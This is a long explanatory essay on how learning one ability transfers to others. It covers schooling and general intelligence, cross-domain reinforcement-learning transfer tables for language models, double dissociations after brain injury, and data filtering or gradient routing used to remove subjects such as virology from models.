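If schooling raises g, scores on each test should rise in proportion to the test's loading on g. An increase of 0.25 standard deviations in g would add 0.2 to a test with a loading of 0.8 and 0.1 to a test with a loading of 0.4. If the test with the lower loading improves more, something other than g must have changed.

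*Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) studied 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took ten tests at about 70. It compared three statistical models, in which schooling affects the later scores only through g, both through g and directly, or only directly. The third model fitted best. In that model, schooling was directly linked to scores on seven tests, most strongly to remembering a story. It had no direct link to repeating digits backwards or to two other tests of holding items in mind.

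The evidence is suggestive, but all three models fitted the data well, and a rise in g combined with uneven changes in particular skills could produce much the same scores. The participants had taken only one test as children, and nearly 60 years of work and ageing separated the two rounds of testing. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not settle the question with their larger collection of studies, because most of the studies reported scores on individual tests and did not estimate g.

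Lövdén and colleagues add that the meaning of the result depends on what g is. If g is a single cause, schooling doesn't seem to change it. If g only summarises narrower abilities that help each other grow, schooling could never act on g directly, and we would expect it to be linked only to particular tests.

### Why a strong g is compatible with weak transfer

The difference in hours explains part of the apparent conflict between the results for schooling and brain training. Nineteen sessions of 25 minutes add up to about eight hours. If a school year has 900 hours of lessons and adds two IQ points at a steady rate, eight hours of school would add about 0.02 points, which is too little for any training experiment to detect. Schooling also teaches a wide range of skills, many of which may be useful on at least one test.

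The strong correlations are compatible with the weak transfer because correlations describe differences between people. If everyone gained ten points on one test and nothing on the others, all the correlations would stay the same.

Weak transfer is compatible with a single cause of general intelligence if practice doesn't change that cause. It is also compatible with the sampling and process-overlap theories if practice mostly adds tricks, like S.F.'s use of running times, or if the shared processes are hard to improve. But if training clearly strengthened a general process and other tasks that use it still did not improve, that would be strong evidence against both the sampling and process-overlap theories.

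Working-memory training experiments are based on the idea that if working memory causes differences in intelligence, improving it should raise intelligence. In several of the trials, however, trainees got better at n-back, the task they had practiced, but did not improve on other working-memory tests. Because their working memory had not improved in general, these trials could not show how a larger working memory would affect reasoning.

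Mutualism has more to explain, since it holds that abilities help each other grow. Detterman (1993) argued that transfer is not an important explanation of intelligence. Yet many small effects can add up to a strong correlation. Suppose each of ten abilities adds 7.5% of its own level to the limit of every other. If the abilities' unaided limits vary independently and equally, the final levels correlate at 0.5. But if training raises one ability by ten points, each of the others eventually rises by only about 1.9. A small trial would probably miss a gain of that size, especially if it tested people after only a few weeks. Lövdén and colleagues cite studies in which vocabulary and reasoning each predicted later growth in the other during late adolescence, as expected under mutualism.

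Weak transfer between two tasks also doesn't prove that they have nothing in common. The adults in these experiments may already have had whatever the tasks share, in which case practice would improve only what is specific to each task.

Most training studies also measure only how well people do on the second task straight away, not how quickly they learn it. Thorndike and Woodworth noted in 1901 that practice might fail to improve a second ability but still help people improve at it faster. The hypothetical pupils who switched from Portuguese to Spanish likewise did badly at first but learned quickly. To measure that kind of closeness, researchers would have to teach the second skill to people with and without training in the first and compare how long they take.

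## Training AI models in one domain and testing them in another

Measuring how much faster people learn one skill when they already have another takes many volunteers and a lot of time. Such experiments are much easier with AI models, because researchers can train identical copies of one model in different domains and then test every copy in every domain. The results fill a table with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. If training in law raises a model's chemistry score almost as much as training in chemistry does, chemistry is close to law for that model, though training in chemistry may not help as much with law.

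The best-known early maps of distances between tasks come from computer vision. In *Taskonomy* (2018), Zamir, Sax and colleagues used pictures of rooms to train a separate network for each of 26 tasks, such as finding edges or estimating how far away surfaces are. They then measured how well each network's internal description of a picture worked for the other tasks after a little further training. *Task2Vec* (2019) describes each task by how sensitive a standard network's weights are to it and treats tasks with similar descriptions as close, which avoids the need to train on every pair of tasks.

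Researchers have since applied the same design to language models, mostly using reinforcement learning (RL). A language model first learns to predict very large amounts of text (pretraining). In RL, it then attempts many problems, usually with a program checking its answers, and the training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely.

### One table as a set of distances

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, each on 5,000 problems from one domain. The logic problems involve characters who always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles are of 36 other types. This table gives the gains in percentage points from the first to the last training step.

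| Trained on | Math test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

The columns are hard to compare because training in logic raises the logic score by 77 points, while no training raises the math score by more than 26. One solution is to divide each gain by the gain from training in the tested domain, then subtract the result from 1 to get a distance. Science training raises the math score by 20.8 points and math training raises it by 25.7, so the distance from science to math is 1 − 20.8 / 25.7 = 0.19. A distance of 0 means that training in the other domain worked just as well, and 1 means that it had no effect.

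| From | To math | To science | To logic | To puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Science | 0.19 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Logic | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Puzzles | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0 |

The distances are very asymmetric. Training on logic transfers almost fully to math (a distance of 0.06), but training on math barely transfers to logic (0.88). Taken literally, the first figure means that a model trained to identify liars in logic puzzles has hardly anything left to learn about math.

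A more plausible explanation is that math improves easily whatever domain the model is trained in. In this table, the results depend much more on the test domain than on the training domain, whereas the distance between two domains should depend on both. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model saw a lot of math in pretraining, so that RL in almost any domain activates that knowledge, and that it saw much less logic and few puzzles.

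These distances also reflect only limited training. Even the copy trained on puzzles solved 29% of the puzzle test, so a copy with a distance of 0 in that column would still be far from mastering the puzzles.

### Training order and negative transfer

All the gains in the first table are positive. In a separate set of evaluations, Yang and colleagues trained copies in two domains, one after the other, and found negative transfer, in which training in one domain lowers performance in another. A copy trained only on science scored 38.3% on the science test, and further training in math reduced this to 25.4%. A copy that learned math first and science second scored 40.8%. If the test had about 200 questions, as one widely used version does, the 2.5-point gain could easily be chance, but the 12.9-point loss probably is not.

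Adding science training lowered the logic score in either order. The score was 88.1% after logic training alone, 83.0% when science training came after logic training, and 80.5% when it came before.

With three domains, the order made an even larger difference. Training on logic, then math, then science gave an average score of 69% across the three, while the reverse order gave 56%. Mixing all the problems together gave 72%. One model could therefore have all three skills at once, so the low scores from bad orders do not show that the domains are incompatible. As with the network that learned blurred images before sharp ones, the difficulty came partly from the order of training.

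### How well the maps agree

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found a similar pattern in larger models. They trained copies of Qwen2.5, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 3,000 problems from each of six domains. The models improved at math, code and science after training in other domains. They hardly improved at logic, questions about tables, or simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) unless they were trained on those domains directly.

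Transfer also depended on difficulty within each domain. Training in other domains helped with easy math and programming tests but much less with competition problems. When the researchers replaced a mixture of math training problems with mostly hard ones, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME competition problems rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a test of short programs, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. The distance from math to code therefore varies with the choice of training problems, even for one model.

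In Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues' *REASONING GYM* (2025), training a small Qwen model on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 24% to 53%. Training in algebra raised the algorithmic score by only 7 points. Training on games raised the algebra score by 22 points but slightly lowered the score on abstract visual puzzles given as text.

Some of the shortest distances are between tasks with an obvious common structure. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), training a 4-billion-parameter model in one price-negotiation setting raised its score in a second from 0.174 to 0.491. Training in the second setting raised its score in the first from 0.318 to 0.502. However, training in the second setting had almost no average effect on scores in the five other environments, even though the model became very good at the setting it was trained in.

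*AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (2026) also found positive transfer mainly within families of similar rules, and negative transfer between incompatible ones. This pattern held only when the input described the game in terms of its objects. With another encoding of the same games, the pattern varied between training runs, so the distances depended partly on the encoding.

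Training a model on some tasks does not always improve its performance on others that seem similar. *MindTopo* (2026) trained models on four of five spatial reasoning tasks at a time and tested them on other spatial tasks. Every trained model did worse than the original model on a question about folded paper, and scores on three-dimensional mazes hardly changed.

The studies disagree most clearly about math. In Yang and colleagues' table, training in other domains transfers well to math, but training in math transfers poorly to every other domain. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates the minimum accuracy that theory guarantees in each domain, and by that measure training in math transfers best. It improved the guaranteed accuracy in all three other domains, while training on database queries slightly worsened it in math.

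Studies can find very different distances between the same two domains. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* that math training raised scores on GPQA, a science test, by about 5 points, almost as much as science training did. That would make the distance from math to science close to 0, while Yang and colleagues' figures for the same two subjects give 0.67. Both teams used small Qwen models, but Wu and colleagues started from versions that already followed instructions well.

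Wu and colleagues also compared the domains by how training in each one changed the network's weights. They calculated the cosine between the changes for each pair of domains, which is 1 if the changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. In a middle layer, the cosine between math and science was 0.022 in the smaller model and 0.051 in the larger one. For every pair that included instruction following or the use of software tools, it was between -0.0023 and 0.0023. The weights show the same grouping as the test scores, with math and science close together. But the cosine is the same whichever domain comes first, so it cannot show whether training transfers better in one direction than the other.

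### Learning the form of the answer

A model can get no credit for a correct answer because the marking program doesn't recognise the answer's format. RL in any domain may train the model to finish its reasoning and put the answer in the right place, which would then raise its scores in other domains, however distant.

This probably explains part of the table above. The science test was GPQA, whose questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Yang and colleagues' copies scored between 8% and 11% before training. A model that does so much worse than guessing probably often fails to give a readable answer. After math training it still scored only 19.6%, so the apparent transfer from math to science could come entirely from giving readable answers more often.

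*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same Qwen3-4B-Base under different conditions. The model scored 43.4% on a version of GPQA before any extra training and the same after math training. Training on questions from the web, mostly in science and engineering, lowered the score to 38.9%, so there is no gain from science-heavy training to use in measuring the distance. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the untrained model scored 71.6%. None of Yang and colleagues' copies scored that high in the table's evaluations, even after training. Testing conditions alone therefore change scores by as much as the gains that researchers want to explain.

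*Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan et al., 2025) compared the base version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with an "instruct" version that developers had further trained to follow instructions. After reinforcement learning (RL) on math, the base model's average score on two sets of logic puzzles rose from 9% to 24%, mostly because its score on one set rose from 0.3% to 21.5%. The instruct version scored 31.5% on that set before RL on math and 29.7% after. Learning to follow the puzzle's instructions could therefore explain most of the base model's gain. On the other set, problems about liars and truth-tellers, the instruct version improved from 10% to 25%, which is better evidence that math training helps with logic.

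Prompt format can also make transfer look negative. In the same study, math training reduced the base model's average coding score from 67% to 61%, but this average combines a rise from 70% to 82% on HumanEval with a fall from 65% to 39% on MBPP, another test of short programs. Math training seems unlikely to improve one kind of simple programming and damage another so badly, and only the MBPP prompt included worked examples. Li and colleagues also report that models do much worse when tested with a different prompt template from the one used in training. However, the instruct version lost 5 and 9 points on the two tests, so some of the harm may be real.

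Researchers have several ways to control for format:

- Yin and colleagues examined the errors on MATH500. Math training raised the score by 8.2 points, of which 7.0 came from fewer reasoning errors and only 1.2 from better-formed answers.
- *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that the original model already answered in the right form. Training on counterexamples to theorems still raised its score from 83% to 88%.
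- Cheng, Hao and colleagues continued each training run until scores stopped rising, and repeated the experiment with the 32-billion model, which was better at following instructions from the start.

Some transfer remains after these controls, especially within math and between math and closely related subjects. But the first two controls cover only gains on math tests. The larger gains that some studies report in coding or puzzles need the same analysis before they can count as evidence that the domains are close.

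### Drawing out old abilities or learning new ones

A model may reason better after RL only because it more often uses abilities it already had from pretraining. Suppose a model tries equations in 50% of its attempts at a problem, a diagram in 30% and a search through cases in 20%. RL in a domain where equations and case searches work but diagrams fail will discourage diagrams. If the model stops using diagrams and the other two methods keep their relative frequencies, it will search through cases in 20 / 70 = 29% of its attempts. It will get better at any untrained puzzle that needs a case search, without having learned anything new about case searches. It will also get worse at any problem that needs a diagram.

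Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) develop this idea mathematically in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* and find some support for it. They compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's solutions before and after math training, using 16 attempts at each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts, but these strategies weren't necessarily new, because a strategy that the original model used 2% of the time would have a 72% chance (0.98¹⁶) of not appearing in 16 attempts.

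The most common test for new abilities is to give the original model many attempts. If it has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will almost certainly fail on a single attempt, but it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If training raises the chance per attempt to 20%, the model does much better on a single attempt, but the original model could already solve the problem.

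The results of this test are mixed. When Wu and colleagues combined their separately trained copies into one model, it beat the original on single attempts at AIME problems, but not when each had 32 attempts. Yin and colleagues' trained models stayed ahead on AIME at every number of attempts up to 32. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that the original 7-billion model caught up with its trained version on AIME at 64 attempts, but the original 32-billion model never did. Training also expanded the range of logic-grid puzzles that both sizes could solve, but the training had included such puzzles.

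Cheng, Huang and colleagues provide the clearest example across domains. After training on math, Qwen solved 51% of the problems in BoxNet, a task it hadn't been trained on, within 1,024 attempts, up from 34% before. On math itself, training usually raised the score for single attempts but lowered it for 1,024 attempts.

Even a gain at 1,024 attempts doesn't prove that the model has learned something new. If the original model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, it has about a 1% chance of solving it in 1,024. If training raises the rate to once in 1,000, the chance rises to about 64%, even though the original model could already solve the problem. Sampling more randomly can also increase the number of problems a model eventually solves.

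Another control is to train a copy of the model with rewards that carry no useful information. Cheng, Hao and colleagues cite experiments in which random or even incorrect rewards substantially improved Qwen's math scores but helped other model families much less. If random rewards raised one copy's math score by 15 points and logic training raised another's by 20, at most 5 of those 20 points could reasonably count as evidence that logic is close to math, though without the control all 20 would look like transfer.

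The most direct control is to choose what the model sees in pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) varied how much of the pretraining data came from a second problem setting. RL produced robust transfer to that setting when it made up at least 1% of the data, but no transfer when it was absent. A small amount of earlier exposure can therefore determine whether two domains look close or far apart in an RL experiment.

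This supports the explanation that Cheng, Hao and colleagues give for their own map, in which math, code and science improve easily because pretraining covered them well. However, they inferred that coverage and did not vary it. Performance on logic and table questions might also be harder to improve because these questions require unusual answer formats.

RL can teach models to combine skills they already have. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned separate functions, such as f and g, but never saw them combined. RL then helped the models learn to calculate f(g(x)), an ability they had lacked, and to combine functions in new settings.

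Distances measured by gains in an untrained domain therefore depend heavily on the background W. If a model already knows most of chemistry from pretraining, training it in law may raise its chemistry score just by making it use that knowledge better, even if the two subjects have little in common.

### Reinforcement learning and imitation

The effect of training on the same math problems also depends on the training method. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared models trained by RL with models trained to imitate written solutions (supervised fine-tuning). Only the RL models generalised well beyond math. Imitation changed the models' internal features and outputs more than RL did, especially on questions that don't need much reasoning.

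A likely reason is that RL trains the model on its own attempts, strengthening every successful strategy it already uses. Imitation trains it on the teacher's strategy instead, and if that strategy is foreign to the model, training may disturb abilities unrelated to math.

Later results complicate the contrast. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen and Google's Gemma by RL on 48,000 math problems from that earlier study, and the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside math. Imitation made Gemma worse at everything outside math but improved Qwen on some tests of knowledge and planning. On one science test, the Qwen model trained by imitation beat the ones trained by RL. The demonstrations came from a larger Qwen model, so Gemma had to imitate a less familiar style.

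Yin and colleagues separated two other parts of RL, the problems and the reward. They trained one copy of a model on math, with a program checking its answers, and another on ordinary conversation, with a separate model trained on human preferences scoring its replies. The copy trained on conversation reached 79.2% on MATH500, compared with 79.8% for the copy trained on math. Conversation training raised the win rate on a conversation test from 4% to 61%, while math training raised it to only 30%. By the measure used above, the distance is 0.07 from conversation to math and 0.55 from math to conversation.

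The preference model may give higher scores to correct reasoning, so this result does not show that mathematical ability is a by-product of good conversation. Most of the gain in math and coding was already there after 1,000 prompts, while conversation scores kept improving with more data. One would expect this difference if the training drew out mathematical ability that the model already had from pretraining.

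### Larger models and agent tasks

Several studies from 2026 use much larger models or train agents, which carry out long tasks by using software. In the largest, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 programming tasks. Its scores rose on all six coding benchmarks they tried. On one that involves building complete software systems, it completed 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1, although none of the training tasks was nearly as long.

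On one benchmark, the original model's typical failed attempt passed 86% of the relevant tests. The researchers conclude that the model learned to finish work carefully and gained little new knowledge of programming. However, every benchmark involved writing software or similar technical work on a computer, so the experiment covers only short distances between domains.

Another Surge AI experiment tested transfer across a longer distance. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 office tasks with spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsers. None involved software engineering, yet the share of real programming problems the model solved on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. On another test of technical work, its score rose from 44.9% to 47.7%, a difference of only two or three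 tasks. The model ran formal tests of its code in 73% of its SWE-Bench Pro attempts, compared with 37.5% before training. Checking one's work is useful in both office tasks and programming, so this habit is a plausible link between the two.

But before RL, the model learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts at the office tasks by another large model, Kimi K2.6, and may have picked up working habits from it. The researchers ran the full training only once and did not try to separate the effects of imitation and RL. Surge AI also built the training tasks in both experiments, so independent replication would be valuable.

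*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict how a computer terminal would respond to commands. Its predictions also improved by about 12 points for both software engineering and web search, and by 5 points for other software tools. The paper attributes this to general knowledge of how environments respond to actions. But the gains appeared within the first 10 steps of reinforcement learning, so the training seems to have drawn out existing knowledge more than added to it.

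Training that seems relevant to agent skills does not always improve them. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), general practice with software tools raised scores on two agent benchmarks by 8 and 10 points, while math, science and coding scores held steady or rose slightly. But when Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to follow detailed instructions, its tool-use score fell by 9.8 points. A person who got better at following instructions would probably not get worse at filling in a form. The model's loss grew as training continued, so it was not just a brief disturbance at the start.

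### From small open models to frontier ones

Most of these maps come from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, often from the Qwen family. Small open models are useful because researchers can train many copies and inspect the weights. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found similar patterns at 7 and 32 billion parameters, which is some evidence that the results aren't specific to one model size.

Other differences between models make it risky to apply these results to untested models. In *Reasoning Gym*, training on generated math tasks raised a small Qwen model's score on an established math benchmark by 9.7 points, but raised the score of a similar-sized Llama model by 1.1. Neither result reliably predicts how much a frontier model with different training data would improve.

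Frontier models have also usually had extensive RL in math, coding and tool use before outsiders can test them. They already give answers in the right form, and developers have probably obtained many of the easy gains from drawing out existing knowledge. Results from small base models may therefore overstate how much further training in one domain would help a frontier model in another. But a larger model may have learned more general methods, which training in one domain could improve everywhere. The experiments so far cannot show which effect is larger.

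Models trained in math improve in code but hardly improve at logic grids, which rules out two extreme views. Under Epoch AI's "deep" reading of benchmark scores, raising one ability should improve every domain, and under the "contingent" reading, each domain should need its own training. Training in certain orders also causes losses, so a developer can't assume that adding a skill will leave the others intact.

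A frontier developer could test transfer between domains much more directly by training copies of its own model in single domains and giving some copies random rewards as a control. It could also compare each copy's gains with how often the tested subject appeared in pretraining, which outsiders usually have to guess. Such experiments would help check Anthropic's account of how Claude Mythos Preview became good at finding security flaws, because testing a copy without the later coding training would show how much of that skill the model already had.

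## Removing one ability and finding shared machinery

Training experiments measure what a learner gains in one domain by practising another. Researchers can also test which abilities remain when one is missing. If a person who no longer understands speech still plays good chess, chess doesn't depend on understanding speech, at least in an adult who already knows the game. Brain injuries sometimes produce such cases, and researchers can create them in AI models by leaving a subject out of the training data or switching off part of the network.

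### What a double dissociation shows

Psychologists call it a dissociation when a person loses one ability and keeps another. A single dissociation may only mean that the lost ability was harder. Suppose that addition and algebra depend on the same resource, and that a healthy adult has 100 units of it. Addition takes 30 units and algebra takes 70. An injury that leaves 50 units will abolish algebra and spare addition. This shows that addition doesn't need algebra, but not that the two rely on different parts of the brain.

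A patient who could do algebra but not addition would refute this explanation, because anyone with 70 units also has 30. The two patients together form a double dissociation. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves in general that no single resource can produce this pattern if having more of it never lowers either score. If Ann does better than Bob at algebra but worse at addition, she would need both more and less of the resource than he has, which is impossible.

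The condition about scores matters because an ability can sometimes lower a score. People who read fluently are slow to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue. Someone who lost the ability to read would do worse on a reading test and might do better at naming the colour, although only one ability had changed. If researchers don't know whether a higher score means more or less of the underlying process, a double dissociation doesn't rule out a single process. The psychologists Dunn and Kirsner raised this limit, and *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* discusses it.

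Two abilities can show a sound double dissociation and still share much of their machinery. Suppose each ability uses 100 parts of the brain and they share 90 of them. An injury to the ten parts that only the first uses will remove the first ability and spare the second, and an injury to the ten that only the second uses will do the reverse. But someone who had built up one ability would need only ten more parts for the other, so the two would be very close in terms of learning.

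A double dissociation does not prove that the brain contains a separate module for each ability. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes modularity as a classical but much criticised assumption behind the method. *Systemic neuropsychology* points out that double dissociations can also appear in artificial networks whose processing is spread over many units. Researchers who compare patients also need to control for factors such as age, education, and the size and cause of the injury, according to *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* (Damasceno, 2010).

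### Language and reasoning after brain injury

Language is an important test case because people often reason in words. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews evidence for a double dissociation between language and thought. The evidence for one side of it comes from people with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. The New York Times (2024) reports that people with aphasia can still do algebra and play chess. Shown that 123 becomes 321, they can also work out that 456 should become 654. Noam Chomsky and other researchers reject the conclusion that language is mainly for communication.

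Kean and colleagues (2026) tested logic more directly. They scanned healthy adults solving logical problems and gave similar problems to people with severe aphasia. According to the preprint, *Evidence from Formal Logical Reasoning*, the brain's language areas were not engaged during the reasoning, and the patients' performance was intact. A scan can show that an area is inactive during a task, and the patients' results show that people can do the task after extensive damage to that area.

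Other researchers have found the opposite in different patients. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* reviews studies by Baldo and colleagues in which stroke patients who did worse at understanding speech and naming things also did worse at sorting cards and completing visual patterns. Patients with aphasia had more trouble with patterns that required working out relations than with those they could solve by matching shapes.

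*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* attributes the disagreement over whether reasoning needs language to the choice of patients. In the well-known cases of preserved reasoning, the patients had mainly lost grammar and could still match words to pictures well above chance, so they may still have been able to talk to themselves silently. According to the paper, settling the question requires patients who cannot produce meaningful language at all, and they are rarer.

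Correlations between language and reasoning deficits after a stroke are weaker evidence than single cases, because a larger stroke is likely to damage both abilities even if neither needs the other. A single patient with intact reasoning and no usable language would show that reasoning can go on without language, but it is hard to establish that such a patient has no inner speech left.

Like the patient who could still solve numerical Sudoku, the people in these cases already had the skills before their injuries. A child who never acquired any language might not learn to reason in the same way.

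### The multiple-demand network

If people have a general problem-solving ability, it might depend on brain regions that work on many kinds of problem. The best-known candidate is the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions that become active during many hard tasks. In 2010, Woolgar, Parr and colleagues linked injuries in such regions to a loss of fluid intelligence (*Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*).

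In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence* (2018), Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues then compared the multiple-demand network with the language system in 80 patients with brain damage. They used brain scans to map how likely each location was to belong to each system, and weighted each patient's damage by that probability. For example, 10 cubic centimetres of damaged tissue with an 80% chance of belonging to the multiple-demand network would count as 8. Damage to the multiple-demand network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, while damage to the language system did not. The pattern was reversed for verbal fluency, which psychologists usually test by asking people to list as many words of a given kind as they can.

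*Do we need language to think?* (MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, 2018) calls this a double dissociation between the two systems, but it is a trend across a group rather than a pair of patients with opposite losses. Verbal fluency also isn't a pure measure of language. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the standard tests of frontal-lobe control.

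*Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, a larger study, disputes the role of the multiple-demand network. It compared 227 patients with 165 healthy people on an advanced version of Raven's matrices. Only patients with frontal injuries did worse than healthy people, and the deficit was greater after injuries on the right. The reported statistics imply that whether someone was a frontal patient, another patient or healthy accounted for roughly 9% of the variance in scores, setting aside any other variables in the analysis. Neither the presence nor the extent of damage to the network made a difference.

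Both sides agree that some injuries lower fluid intelligence much more than others. They disagree about which regions matter, especially the parietal ones. The case for a distinct system behind fluid intelligence is therefore stronger than the case for this particular network.

The network may also be less general than its name suggests. Smith and colleagues note that a loss of fluid intelligence predicts patients' difficulties on several standard tests of mental control, but not on a task closer to everyday life. The McGovern Institute reports that in scans by Kean and colleagues, the network was active when people worked out a rule from examples but did not seem to be involved when they judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises. These two kinds of reasoning may rely on partly different systems.

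### Leaving a subject out of a model's training

Brain injuries remove abilities that people have already learned. With a language model, researchers can remove a subject from the pretraining data and see what the model learns without it. This experiment comes much closer to Arbital's definition of separate domains, because that definition concerns what an agent can learn.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter discarded every document with two or more terms from a list of technical keywords, removing 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the other versions of the filter, a second program checked some or all of the flagged documents and put back those that seemed harmless. All the models trained on the same total amount of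 text.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Four filtered models |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0–36.8% |
| Threat-related biology, each answer judged separately | 36.3% | 24.4–26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2–44.8% |
| Everyday physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.4% | 75.7–78.4% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.1% | 47.3–54.1% |
| Plausible continuations (HellaSwag) | 55.8% | 55.4–55.9% |

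Guessing would score about 25% on the biology tests. When the models had to judge each answer separately, filtering removed nearly all of their advantage over guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they kept between half and two-thirds of it. Some of this may be skill at taking tests. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set of questions, though they tested the models without the questions that were easiest to guess. The models may also have inferred some answers from the ordinary biology that remained in the data.

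The average over the four general tests was 56.1% without filtering and between 55.5% and 57.9% with it. Small differences between these scores mean little. For example, one filtered model gained seven points at predicting the last word of a passage, but knowing less about pathogens probably didn't help with that. The results rule out a large loss of general ability, so a model of this size can learn common sense and general knowledge without this part of biology.

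These results are less informative about close neighbours such as the rest of biology and medicine, where any loss of ability should be greatest. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) targeted medicine, using a filter that could remove individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole documents. A biography of a surgeon may contain two paragraphs of medicine and twenty of history, and a document filter removes all of them. Filtering tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering documents did, with less damage to other abilities. Part of the apparent closeness between two subjects can therefore come from how often they appear in the same document.

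### Confining a subject to part of a network

Another approach is to let the model learn the subject but confine that learning to a part of the network that researchers can later switch off. In an early version, *Gradient Routing* (2024) directed learning from 20 tokens labelled as related to virology to a small region in the first eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Switching off that region at first greatly worsened predictions on both virology and general text. After a little more training, the error was still 0.182 higher on virology text but only 0.032 higher on general text. Most of the lasting damage was therefore specific to virology, even with so few labelled tokens.

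Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, applied an improved method to biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. It treats articles in three ways:

- articles that are clearly about biology change only the reserved part of the network;
- articles that are clearly about something else train the rest of the network while the reserved part is switched off;
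- uncertain articles change both parts in the usual way.

After training, the researchers set the reserved part to zero. They compared the result with two filters, one that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of performance on general knowledge, or on the subjects nearest to biology, their method left the model worse at biology than either filter did. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%.

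Shilov and colleagues also trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, reserving about 3% of the attention heads and hidden units for Spanish. Spanish stories that weren't labeled as Spanish still mostly changed the reserved part. Once that part had learned some Spanish, ordinary training tended to add more there. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

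Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their network has a large, always-active core and a small module for each special subject. They measure the result by a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needs to reach the same error. A ratio of 1 means the model does as well on the subject as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0 means it has learned nothing useful for the subject.

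One experiment used topics of children's stories as the domains. A model that had never seen stories about deadlines had a compute ratio of 0.65 on them, and the modular network with the deadlines module switched off had a ratio of 0.61. Most of the improvement in training comes early, so these models had learned most of what they needed for deadlines from other stories. By this measure the topics are close, as expected for stories that share a simple vocabulary and grammar.

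Roland and colleagues then gave an 800-million-parameter model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off a module removed the model's ability in that subject about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data would have, and the core performed nearly as well on general text as an ordinary model. The researchers could also switch on several modules together without loss.

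These methods deliberately separate the subjects during training. They show that a network can hold virology in a removable part and still work well, but not that ordinary training would produce this separation.

More surprisingly, when Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between models with and without a subject widened with size, while the loss of ability in everything else stayed small. Rathi and Radford found the same for medicine. Filtering made their largest models need about 7,000 times as much computation to reach a given level on medical text.

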